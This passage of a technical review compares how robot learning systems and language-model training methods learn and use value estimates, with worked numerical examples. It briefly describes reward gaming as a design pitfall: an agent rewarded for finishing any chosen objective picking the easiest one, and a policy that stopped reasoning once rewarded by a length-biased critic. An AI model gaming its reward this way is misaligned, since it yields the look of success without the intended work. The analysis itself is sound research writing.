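Both parts also depend on the camera images and the task. A value function estimates the advantage of each recorded movement, and the system converts this estimate into a short text label, positive or negative. During training, the label comes after the subtask and before the movements, so the second term becomes log p(movements | subtask, label) and the first doesn't change. When the robot is performing a task, it gets the positive label and produces movements like those that had a high advantage.

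A model trained to reproduce the recorded subtasks doesn't learn which ones lead to success. Suppose that in one situation the recordings contain subtasks A and B equally often, and attempts succeed 80% of the time after A and 20% after B. The model learns to write each subtask half the time. Unless better movements make up for the poor choices, the robot then succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always choosing A would give 80%.

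If the label came before the subtask, reward could influence the choice. Suppose the label recorded whether the attempt succeeded. Since 80% of the successful attempts used A, a robot given the positive label would choose A 80% of the time and succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of attempts. This is better than copying but worse than always choosing A.

The advantage in π\*0.6 measures progress on the whole task, because the value function predicts how many steps remain until the task is finished. SeeQ's values cover only the current subtask. Both systems learn by imitation which subtask to attempt. SHARSA uses learned values to choose its objectives, but a program computed the rewards from simulated recordings. None of this work tests whether a physical robot can learn from real reward which objective to choose.

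### Objectives missing from the list

An agent can only select from the suggestions it receives. If a mop would clean the spill 95% of the time but nobody suggests it, the agent may learn the correct value of every suggestion and still never do better than using the towel.

Sampling more suggestions helps if the source sometimes produces good ones. Suppose that 2% of the subgoals an imitation policy proposes are good. The chance of getting at least one good subgoal is 15% with eight proposals and about 48% (1 − 0.98³²) with 32, and it takes 149 proposals to reach 95%. But if the values are noisy, a longer list also increases maximization bias. Sampling also can't find a subgoal that the policy never proposes, just as SeeQ can't select a movement that its policy never proposes.

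An agent can also have a fallback for when every suggestion is poor, such as asking the planner for another list. To decide when to use it, the agent needs a score that can be low for all the suggestions at once. The language model's scores in the spill example add up to 1, so at least one of three suggestions must get a third or more, however bad they all are. Estimates of success or reward can all be low, but they have to be calibrated because the agent compares them with a fixed threshold.

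### Good objectives badly carried out

When an attempt fails, the objective may have been wrong or the robot may have pursued it badly. A contextual bandit gets a reward of 0 in both cases. If a worn gripper drops the towel twice, the bandit lowers its expected value for towels.

The agent can separate the two causes if it also records whether it reached the objective. When an objective is worth nothing unless the robot reaches it, its value is

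chance of reaching it × expected reward once reached

Suppose the robot succeeds in fetching the towel half the time, and the towel then cleans the counter 90% of the time. It succeeds in fetching the sponge 90% of the time, but the sponge then cleans the counter only 40% of the time. The expected value is 0.45 for the towel and 0.36 for the sponge, so the towel is slightly better.

If the robot now drops the towel and α = 0.2, a single estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.36. With separate estimates, the chance of reaching the objective falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the product is also 0.36. The robot's immediate choice is the same either way, but the separate estimates still show that a towel works well once the robot has it. Practising the grasp until it succeeds 90% of the time would raise the towel's value to 0.81, while fetching the sponge perfectly would raise its value only to 0.40.

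Old records of objectives therefore go out of date as the robot improves. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues proposed replacing the objective in an old record with one that would make the robot's current movement policy likely to produce the recorded movements. The record then shows how the robot would pursue the new objective now.

SHARSA's training targets leave out failed attempts to reach a subgoal, because the subgoal in each training example is a situation the recording did reach. Q(s,w,g) therefore describes what follows once the agent reaches w and doesn't account for the chance that it won't. If one subgoal is valuable but hard to reach and another is slightly less valuable but easy, Q will be higher for the hard one. Taking proposals from an imitation policy limits this problem, since the policy mostly suggests subgoals that the recordings reached from similar situations.

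### Objectives that weren't worth reaching

An agent can also pursue an objective perfectly and earn no reward for the task. If it were rewarded for completing whichever objective it chose, it would learn to choose the easiest. In the spill example, asking for help has a 95% chance of success, and "stay where you are" would have 100%. The reward for completing an objective can train the agent's movements, but its choice of objective has to depend on the reward for the task.

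Singh and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in SeeQ. A robot packing groceries might knock over a second item while packing the first. This makes the next subtask harder, but the current subtask's value doesn't fall, because that subtask is no less likely to succeed.

Suppose a fast movement packs the first item 95% of the time but knocks over the second item 40% of the time. Knocking over the second item lowers the chance of packing it from 90% to 50%. A careful movement packs the first item 85% of the time and never disturbs the second. A value function for the subtask of packing the first item assigns 0.95 to the fast movement and 0.85 to the careful one. But the fast movement leads to both items being packed with probability 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.70, while the careful movement does so with probability 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77.

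Singh and colleagues suggest combining the subtask's value with an estimate of its later consequences. The target for an option already includes such an estimate as its last term, the value of the situation in which the option ends. That term also brings back a longer chain of estimates, which SeeQ avoids by stopping at the end of each subtask. In the grocery example, the estimate of later consequences would have to be fairly accurate to be useful, because the careful movement is better by only about 0.06.

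## Robots that learn values from their own attempts

A robot that practises learns what happens when it acts on its own estimates, which recordings can't show. This evidence is slow to collect. One attempt at making coffee can take more than three minutes, and people often have to judge the result and reset the equipment. Researchers have therefore designed methods that reuse old attempts and need only a few hundred or a few thousand new ones.

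### From automatic grasping to human help

In an early large-scale example, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, which took about 800 robot-hours over four months. A robot received a reward of 1 if it was holding an object above a certain height at the end of an attempt and 0 if not, with a penalty of 0.05 for each earlier step. No person had to judge the result, because the system compared camera images after the robot had dropped the object back into the bin.

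QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning. A gripper can move in any direction, so the agent can't find the best action by scoring them all. Instead, it scores 64 random movements, then 64 more that resemble the best six. It calculates its targets with a version of clipped double Q-learning.

The robots made their first attempts using a simple script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, then switched to the learned policy once it could succeed half the time. After training on the 580,000 recorded attempts alone, they picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of tests. After further training that included another 28,000 attempts with the policy they were learning, about 5% more data, they succeeded in 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new attempts quickly corrected values that were too high for movements missing from the records. This explanation would fit the results on recorded data, but they inferred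 it from the success rates.

Most tasks are harder than grasping to learn by trial and error, because a weak policy may never succeed at them. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which deals with this by letting a person take over while the robot practises. The agent stores human demonstrations and corrections in its replay memory and learns from them off-policy. According to *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL can learn difficult tasks quickly but trains a separate policy from scratch for each one. It is still used as a baseline, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also combines practice with human corrections and compares the two methods on five physical tasks.

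More recent systems start from a large vision-language-action model that can already attempt many tasks, then use real-world reward to make it faster and more reliable.

### Predicting the time left

π\*0.6, which the company Physical Intelligence described in November 2025, learns to predict how long the robot still needs. Its training method, RECAP, gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. If success is certain, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. The system then divides by the length of the longest attempt at that task, so that all values lie between −1 and 0.

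Suppose the longest attempt lasts 200 seconds and a failure counts as −1. If the robot is certain to succeed in 40 more seconds, the value is −40/200 = −0.2. With a 20% chance of failure, the value is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.36, the same as for a certain success in 72 more seconds. Because the value combines speed and reliability, it doesn't give the chance of success alone.

The value network takes the camera images and the instruction and outputs a probability for each of 201 bins of possible return. It learns with a cross-entropy loss from the return that followed each recorded situation, so it uses no bootstrapping. In the example, it could put 80% of the probability at −0.2 and 20% at −1, but the system uses only the mean.

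Amin and colleagues improve the policy in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes over to correct mistakes.
2. The system retrains the value function on all the attempts at that task so far, including demonstrations.
3. It uses the values to estimate the advantage of each recorded movement and labels those above a threshold as positive.
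4. It retrains the policy on the labelled movements, and the robot then works with the positive label.

The advantage compares the situation now with the situation 50 steps later, or one second at the robot's control rate. Measured in steps, it is

advantage = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

If the estimate goes from −2,000 to −1,900, the advantage is +50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot knocks over the cup and the estimate falls to −2,300, the advantage is −350. This formula uses a later estimate only to label the movement, so an error in that estimate can't spread to other values.

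For most tasks, the researchers set the advantage threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts they used 10%, because the policy trained on demonstrations was already reliable but slow. Because the threshold is chosen to label a set share of the data positive, the labels depend almost entirely on the ranking of the advantages, so a poorly calibrated value function could still yield a good policy.

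### How much π\*0.6 improved

The researchers tested π\*0.6 on robots with two arms and three cameras. The starting policy had already learned from demonstrations, and the table shows the effect of further training on the robots' own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
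| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | 0 | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
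| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 s | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

Most of the gain in espresso throughput must have come from speed. If failures halved and the final success rate was above 90%, the starting rate was probably at least 80%. That improvement alone can't double the number of successes per hour. Progress wasn't always steady. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

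How the system used its values also mattered. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used two other methods to train policies on the same robot data. One was advantage-weighted regression, which imitates movements more strongly the higher their advantage. The other was PPO, a common method that directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP. The policy trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly.

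The collar test is less clear evidence for learning from reward alone. Amin and colleagues write that the robot learned to avoid this mistake without any human corrections, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 attempts with corrections for the same test. The T-shirts and shorts are a better example because the robot had no corrections there in either account.

One trained robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. Training still required people to label results, correct mistakes and reset the equipment.

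### Learning from a fleet

Learning while Deploying (LWD), from May 2026, trains one policy for eight tasks on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involve restocking a grocery shop. The other four are brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which take three to five minutes each. The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Like the chunked critics tested in simulators, LWD's critic evaluates sequences of movements, here one second long. A second network predicts how the critic's values are distributed over the sequences that robots or people chose in similar situations. LWD takes a quantile of that distribution as the value of the situation, where the quantile at level τ is the lowest value that at least a fraction τ of the recorded choices don't exceed. The critic's target is

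r + γ³⁰ × (quantile for the situation one second later)

The exponent is 30 because each second contains 30 movement commands. The quantile serves the same purpose as the expectile in Implicit Q-Learning. In the bowl records, 20% of the grasps were worth 0.6 and 80% were worth 0.2. The quantile is 0.2 for any τ up to 0.8 and 0.6 for any τ above that, whereas the expectile rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.6 as τ increases.

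LWD lowers τ when the distribution is spread over many bins:

τ = base level − 0.3 × entropy

The entropy is 0 if one bin has all the probability and 1 if all 201 bins have equal shares. The base level is 0.6 while LWD learns from recordings and 0.9 while the robots practise. τ also has upper and lower limits. For the bowl records, the entropy is only about 0.1, so τ is slightly below the base level. The same records would then give the situation a value of 0.2 during training on recordings and 0.6 during practice. If the probability were spread evenly over all the bins, τ during practice would drop to 0.6.

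The distribution in LWD describes the values of different actions, not the different outcomes of one action. A grasp that succeeds half the time has a single value of 0.5, however random its results. Wang and colleagues treat a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty, but it can be wide because some recorded actions are much better than others. In that case, LWD becomes cautious when the choice of action matters most.

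LWD improves the policy by calculating how a small change to a movement would affect the critic's value, then training the policy to shift its movements in the direction that raises that value. π\*0.6 can't do this because its value function scores situations, not actions.

LWD first learned from 652 hours of recordings, about half of which were demonstrations. The rest were attempts by earlier policies and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways the tasks could go wrong. The robots then practised for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours of data. In a test of the system, half of the new attempts were available for training within 41 seconds of finishing, and new versions of the policy typically reached the robots in 38 seconds.

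### What the fleet learned

Wang and colleagues compared LWD with imitation of demonstrations, with their own version of RECAP, and with HG-DAgger, which imitates both demonstrations and human corrections. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Grocery average | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | Long-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
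| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| RECAP, their version | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| LWD before practice | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| LWD after practice | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Across all eight tasks, LWD averaged 0.95 after practice. Practice raised the average on the long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91 but made little difference on the grocery tasks, where scores were already high. LWD also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster than the imitation policy.

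Trained raters scored the long tasks by giving each part 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a success on the second try, and 0 for a failure. The task score is the average over its parts, so it isn't a success rate. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot finished every attempt with a few flaws, or that each part failed 9% of the time. In the second case, only 57% of attempts at a task with six independent parts would be free of failures. The raters followed fixed rules, but deciding what counts as a small flaw still takes judgement.

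The comparison with RECAP tests an adapted version of the method rather than π\*0.6 itself, which started from a different model and trained a specialist policy for each task. Wang and colleagues had to adapt RECAP to train a single policy for eight tasks. They gave it two rounds of practice, each about 60 robot-hours, for twice as much practice as LWD. But its practice data came from autonomous attempts, while LWD could also learn from corrections. This version of RECAP also didn't use the 316 hours of earlier attempts and deliberate exploration in LWD's recordings.

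They also used one advantage threshold for all eight tasks, set so that 30% of all the data counted as positive, whereas π\*0.6 uses a separate threshold for each task. Suppose the advantages in one task are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 and those in another between −0.1 and 0.1, with equal amounts of data. A shared threshold would label about 14% of the movements in the first task as positive and 46% in the second. The policy would then get few positive examples from the first task, even if the value function ranked that task's movements perfectly.

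A more controlled test changed only how LWD learned its values, replacing the predicted distribution and its quantile with an ordinary expectile. The long-task average was 0.72 before practice and 0.78 afterwards, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for the full method. On the grocery tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

Adjusting τ may account for part of this. When the researchers fixed τ at 0.52, its average during training on recordings, the policy scored 0.84 over all eight tasks before practice, compared with 0.88 when τ could vary. The expectile version also scored 0.84. So before practice, predicting a distribution brought no overall gain unless LWD also used it to adjust τ. The researchers didn't report the same test after practice, when the advantage over the expectile was largest.

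### Complete returns or later estimates

RECAP learns values from complete returns, while LWD learns them from value estimates at later steps. Amin and colleagues chose complete returns for RECAP because they found them simple and highly reliable, though they acknowledge that an off-policy critic could in principle do better. Complete returns avoid a chain of estimates, through which errors can build up from the end of an attempt to its start.

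LWD does have such a chain. A four-minute attempt contains about 240 one-second sequences. If each target added an error of 0.001 during practice, the value at the start would be too high by about 0.17, even after discounting. When training on recordings of the long tasks, LWD uses targets that span ten sequences, which would cut the excess to about 0.02. During practice it goes back to one-second targets because the researchers found longer ones less effective. They suggest that longer targets are more likely to mix the robot's movements with a person's.

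The main argument for learning from later estimates, or bootstrapping, is that old attempts stay useful as the robot improves. Suppose the robot used to spill half of its coffees after setting up the machine correctly and now spills only one in ten. Complete returns from the old attempts still give a 50% chance of success after a correct set-up, and training on equal numbers of old and new attempts gives an estimate of 70%. With bootstrapping, the estimate can rise to 90% even when the robot learns from an old record, because the target contains the current value of the next situation. Bootstrapping can also combine a good start from one attempt with a good finish from another.

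Wang and colleagues attribute LWD's gains on long tasks partly to bootstrapping, but their evidence for this is weak. The expectile test compared two bootstrapped methods, so it can't show whether bootstrapping beats complete returns. The weaker method bootstrapped and had the extra recordings, yet it scored 0.78 on the long tasks, almost the same as RECAP's 0.77. This suggests that bootstrapping alone wasn't enough to produce the gap between LWD and RECAP.

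The physical tests of SeeQ came closer to isolating the difference between complete returns and bootstrapping, but the two gave similar results when the values covered whole tasks. Neither approach has a clear advantage on physical robots yet.

### Warming up the values before practice

A robot's skill can drop when it starts practicing, as happened with CQL in simulation. A critic trained only on demonstrations may have little data on the situations the robot reaches after a mistake.

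*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adds a warm-up to prevent this. The policy and critic are first trained with Cal-QL on 50 demonstrations of a task. The robot then makes a small batch of attempts, and training continues on a mixture of these and the demonstrations. When the robot starts to learn continuously from practice, the critic has already been trained on the kinds of mistakes this policy makes.

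During practice, FORCE also uses its values to choose which movements to imitate. For each situation in the robot's own attempts, the policy proposes 20 movements, and the critic calculates their average value. If the recorded movement's value is at least as high as that average, the policy imitates it. Otherwise, the policy imitates the proposals at or above the average, giving more weight to those with higher values. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the recorded movement has a value of 0.3, the policy ignores the recorded movement and learns from proposals with values of 0.5 or more. The method depends on the critic ranking these movements correctly, because the policy will imitate a movement whose inflated value puts it at or above the average.

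The researchers tested FORCE on six tasks with one robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and wiping a whiteboard. With 20 to 40 minutes of practice per task, FORCE raised its average success rate from 48.3% to 98.3%. A policy that only imitated demonstrations averaged 45.0%. Practice also shortened FORCE's average attempt from 115 steps to 39. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded but didn't correct the robot.

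These gains are for the whole method. The researchers tested the warm-up separately only in simulation, where it cut the average practice needed to reach 80% success from 20,000 steps to 13,500 over four tasks. They also don't report how many physical attempts each percentage is based on. FORCE scored 100% on five of the six tasks, but if each score came from 20 attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

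### What human corrections do to the values

A person's correction shows the robot how to recover from a mistake it made. π\*0.6 labels every corrective movement positive, whatever its estimated advantage. This is reasonable if the person corrects the robot well, but the policy will also learn from clumsy corrections. LWD stores corrections as ordinary steps and gives them the same final reward as the rest of the attempt, so the critic can learn that some corrections were poor.

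Corrections are less useful for improving speed. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over from the robot disrupts the attempt and that even experts don't correct consistently. As their robot approached the speed of the people who had demonstrated laundry folding, good corrections became hard to give. The results for HG-DAgger suggest that imitating corrections has limits. It raised the average score for the long tasks from 0.68 to 0.73 but lowered the score for tea from 0.64 to 0.60.

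Corrections can also make learned values too high. Suppose the robot puts a cup in the wrong place. It would recover and finish the task 20% of the time on its own and 90% of the time with a person's help. If people step in half the time, 55% of the recorded attempts from that situation succeed. A critic that fits these records perfectly will output 0.55, which is 0.35 too high for a robot working alone. The robot may then take too little care to avoid misplacing the cup.

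Bootstrapping doesn't remove this error. The movements recorded after the mistake include the person's, and a value estimated at a high quantile will mostly reflect those because they lead to success. That estimate is right only if the robot has learned to make the same corrections. An engineer could check this by comparing predictions with outcomes in attempts where nobody was allowed to help.

### Did the predictions match the outcomes?

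The papers on π\*0.6, LWD and FORCE do not compare predicted returns with realised returns, even for attempts with help. They report how well the robots did, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the learned values are.

Amin and colleagues plotted their value function's output during several attempts. It fell when the robot made a mistake and rose when the robot made quick progress. Wang and colleagues published similar plots, which they call "qualitative diagnostics", for one successful and one failed attempt at making tea. The most likely value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 in the successful attempt, and from about 0.5 to 0.6 in the failed one before levelling off.

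The rise in estimated value during the successful attempt is weaker evidence than it looks. LWD discounts by a factor of 0.9999 per movement command, and a five-minute attempt contains 9,000 commands. Even if success were certain from the start, the correct value would rise from about 0.41 to 1 over the attempt. A critic that had learned only how much time was left could produce almost the same curve. The failed attempt is more informative, because the estimated value stopped rising when the robot stopped making progress. But two attempts are too few to show whether the estimates are right on average.

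Properly checking the calibration of the value predictions would take little extra robot time, because the researchers already run test attempts. They could record the prediction at the start of each attempt and at a few later points, then compare these predictions with the returns that followed. For π\*0.6, this would mean comparing the predicted time left with the actual time, and counting each failure as its penalty. The predictions might well be too pessimistic, because the value function learns partly from older, slower attempts.

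For LWD, it is harder to guess whether the values are too high or too low. They could be too high because its quantile favours the better recorded choices, or too low because the robots keep improving. The check would also need a record of whether each long task succeeded as a whole, because that is what the critic predicts. The published scores instead give partial credit for completing parts of the task.

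## Language models and online services that learn from users or automatic checks

The robot papers don't compare learned values with measured outcomes, but this comparison is much easier to make with language models. A program can have a language model finish the same half-written answer hundreds of times and count how often the finished answers are correct, whereas a robot can't return to the exact moment before it spilled coffee. Researchers have used this method to test learned values, with mixed results. Many training systems no longer learn values at all.

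### PPO and GRPO

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check usually gives a reward at the end of the answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

PPO, the policy-training method in the π\*0.6 comparison, normally uses a critic, often a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of a token. In the simplest version, the critic learns to predict the final reward at every token, and a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. If the critic predicts 0.3 halfway through an answer that turns out to be correct and receives a reward of 1, the next token has an advantage of +0.7.

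A critic this large is expensive. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put its memory use at 112 GB for a language model with 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called GRPO, which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the formula as

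advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight.

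The group mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value, so it needs no training and can't go out of date, but it is noisy. For a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, calculate a typical error of 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with 16, if each answer's own reward is left out of its baseline.

### What the group average leaves out

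GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer sets up an equation correctly but has a mistake in the last line, GRPO makes both the set-up and the mistake less likely. This can average out over many answers, because good set-ups appear more often in correct ones, but it takes more data than crediting the right step directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their model's solutions had little or no effect on the chance of success.

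GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes this as a central problem for agents on hard tasks. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail about two times out of three (0.95⁸ = 0.66). A critic with the correct estimate of 0.05 would still give each failed answer a small negative advantage at the start, but the model would still have no correct answer to learn from.

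Some prompts can't be repeated. For example, once an agent has sent a customer a refund, it can't go back and try other replies to the same request. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online settings often give feedback on only one attempt per prompt, and proposes a method that trains on single attempts. Even when prompts can be repeated, a method that trains on groups of answers to the same prompt has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

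### A critic that recognises hard problems

Most papers on these critics report explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (reward − prediction)/variance of reward

It is 1 if every prediction equals the reward and 0 if the critic does no better than a constant. Because it ignores any error shared by all the predictions, it doesn't measure calibration. For the three grasp critics in the first section, it is 0 for the base-rate critic and 0.17 for both the over-optimistic critic and the correct one.

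Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic more directly. At steps within a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems, they had the model finish the solution 256 times and used the success rate as the correct value. The critic's estimates for this model were within 0.05 of the correct value at most about 65% of the time, even though the critics in their experiments had explained variances of 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally suggest that they were well trained. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at giving the highest value to the best of five sampled next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution.

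A critic can explain most of the variance in rewards by recognising which problems are hard. To choose between steps, it has to compare attempts at the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured these two abilities separately in a critic for a 4-billion-parameter model. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing gives 0.5). After 256 tokens of each answer, the critic's AUC across all problems was 0.958. Among answers to the same problem, it started near 0.5 and reached 0.84 after 4,096 tokens. Early in an answer, the critic therefore provided little more than an estimate of the problem's difficulty, which GRPO gets from its group average.

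The usual training target may contribute to this. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) splits the critic's average squared error within one answer into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (average v − R)² + variance of v within the answer

Suppose an answer succeeds, so R = 1, and the critic's estimates for its two halves are 0.2 and 0.8. The average squared error is 0.34. If both estimates were 0.5, the error would be 0.25, even if the chance of success rose from 0.2 to 0.8. With unlimited data, the correct values still have the lowest error, because failed answers push the estimates in the opposite direction. But with limited data, training can shrink the differences between steps that the critic is supposed to detect.

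Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic by generating nine extra continuations from each step and using their average reward as the step's value. These estimates were within 0.05 of the correct value 70% to 90% of the time. Each update of the 7-billion-parameter model took up to twice as long as with PPO, but training reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. The method needs an environment that a program can restart from any point.

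### Repairing critics for long answers

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) traced PPO's poor results on long answers to two faults in how it learned values. One was the critic's starting point. Engineers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model that has only learned to score finished answers. The copy gives lower scores to unfinished text, so its estimates rise as the answer gets longer, and each rise counts as an advantage for the tokens before it. Early tokens get the largest false advantage. In the experiments, the language model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell.

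The second fault was the use of λ = 0.95, a common setting in other kinds of reinforcement learning. A reward 100 tokens away then has a weight of about 0.006, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own estimates. Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The table gives scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, in percent:

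| Method | Up to 8,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | not reported |
| VC-PPO with λ = 1 for both | 29.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, made further changes, including a λ for the policy that rises with the length of the answer. It scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and 5 for plain PPO. Without the critic's early training, VAPO scored 11, which is strong evidence that a poorly initialized critic can ruin training. The comparison with DAPO is weaker evidence for critics, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and removing that step alone erased 6 points of its 10-point lead. VAPO also still generates 16 answers to each prompt, so it doesn't avoid the extra computation that groups require.

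The same early training also helps agents that act over many steps. *T1* (2026) trains agents to work in a computer terminal. Without early training, its critic started with an explained variance of −33.6, meaning that its errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards did, and explained variance was negative at 30 of 58 recorded steps. With early training, it never went below 0 and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. In *EVPO* (2026), the critic had a similar slow start on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and did worse than a constant prediction for about the first 150 training steps. However, explained variance can stay positive while the agent gets worse, as happened with one critic on a search task in *EasyPPO* (2026).

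### Critics that reason first

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026) tested whether larger critics would predict better. They kept an 8-billion-parameter language model fixed, trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The errors were about the same at every size and varied a lot between seeds. The researchers argue that an ordinary critic does too little computation because it has to produce a value in one pass through the network. Judging a half-finished proof may require working through it.

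Their own critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the language model's average success rate, and it earns a reward of 1 − (outcome − prediction)². Its errors were lower at every size and fell as the critic got larger. The next table shows how often each critic picked the best of several candidate steps:

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
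|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Both critics did better than guessing, whereas PPO's critic in the 2024 test did not for most of its training. Even the better of the two failed to pick the best of eight steps two-thirds of the time. The trained policies differed only slightly in their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with GRPO at 50.2%, VC-PPO at 50.4% and the policy with the reasoning critic at 51.9%. Each round of training with the reasoning critic also took about 2.1 times as much computing as standard PPO. VC-PPO had a large lead over GRPO in 2025 but almost none in this comparison, which used a smaller model and different training problems.

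### The case for keeping a critic

The main argument for critics is that, unlike a group average, they can value a single step, learn from one attempt, and score an unfinished answer. These advantages should matter more as agents take on longer tasks. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), critics for agents that use tools reached explained variances of 0.76 and 0.79 on attempts not used in training, so useful predictions are possible outside mathematics.

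Venkatraman and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with the group average on three sets of tasks. The critic led to better policies on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, slightly worse ones on predicting what programs do, and worse ones on Sudoku. They then gave the critic information that the policy didn't have, such as the solved Sudoku grid, and the policy trained with this critic did best on all three. The extra information makes the baseline more accurate, and it doesn't bias the policy's updates as long as it doesn't depend on the token being judged.

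They also tried mixing the two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other answers + ρ × critic's estimate

Training starts with ρ = 0, and ρ rises if the critic improves the prediction of rewards in earlier batches. The mixture beat the critic alone on all four groups of tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku. These tests used models with about 4 billion parameters and two or three seeds, and the critics required extra computing power. The results support using the group average until a critic has proved accurate on the task.

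When advantages use complete returns, an inaccurate critic used as a baseline only adds noise, but *Start Classifying* notes that the noise can be lopsided. If the correct value is 0.6 and the critic outputs 0.9, a success gets an advantage of only +0.1 and a failure gets −0.9.

The errors matter more if the critic's output becomes the reward. Li and colleagues' critic gave longer answers lower scores than shorter answers to the same problem with the same outcome. When they rewarded a policy with those scores, it stopped reasoning. Subtracting the effect of length and converting each score to 0 or 1 fixed this, and the policy then did as well as one trained with the automatic checker. The critic had already learned from about 560,000 checked answers, so the method still depended on real reward.

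### Asking an agent for its own forecast

An agent built on a language model can also write a forecast of its chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the correct forecast at each step as the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything so far. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a critic estimates this same probability. A critic is trained on outcomes, and the training system uses its estimates to calculate advantages. The written forecast, however, is part of the agent's text, and unless someone has trained the agent to forecast, outcomes have never corrected it and it has no effect on the agent's training.

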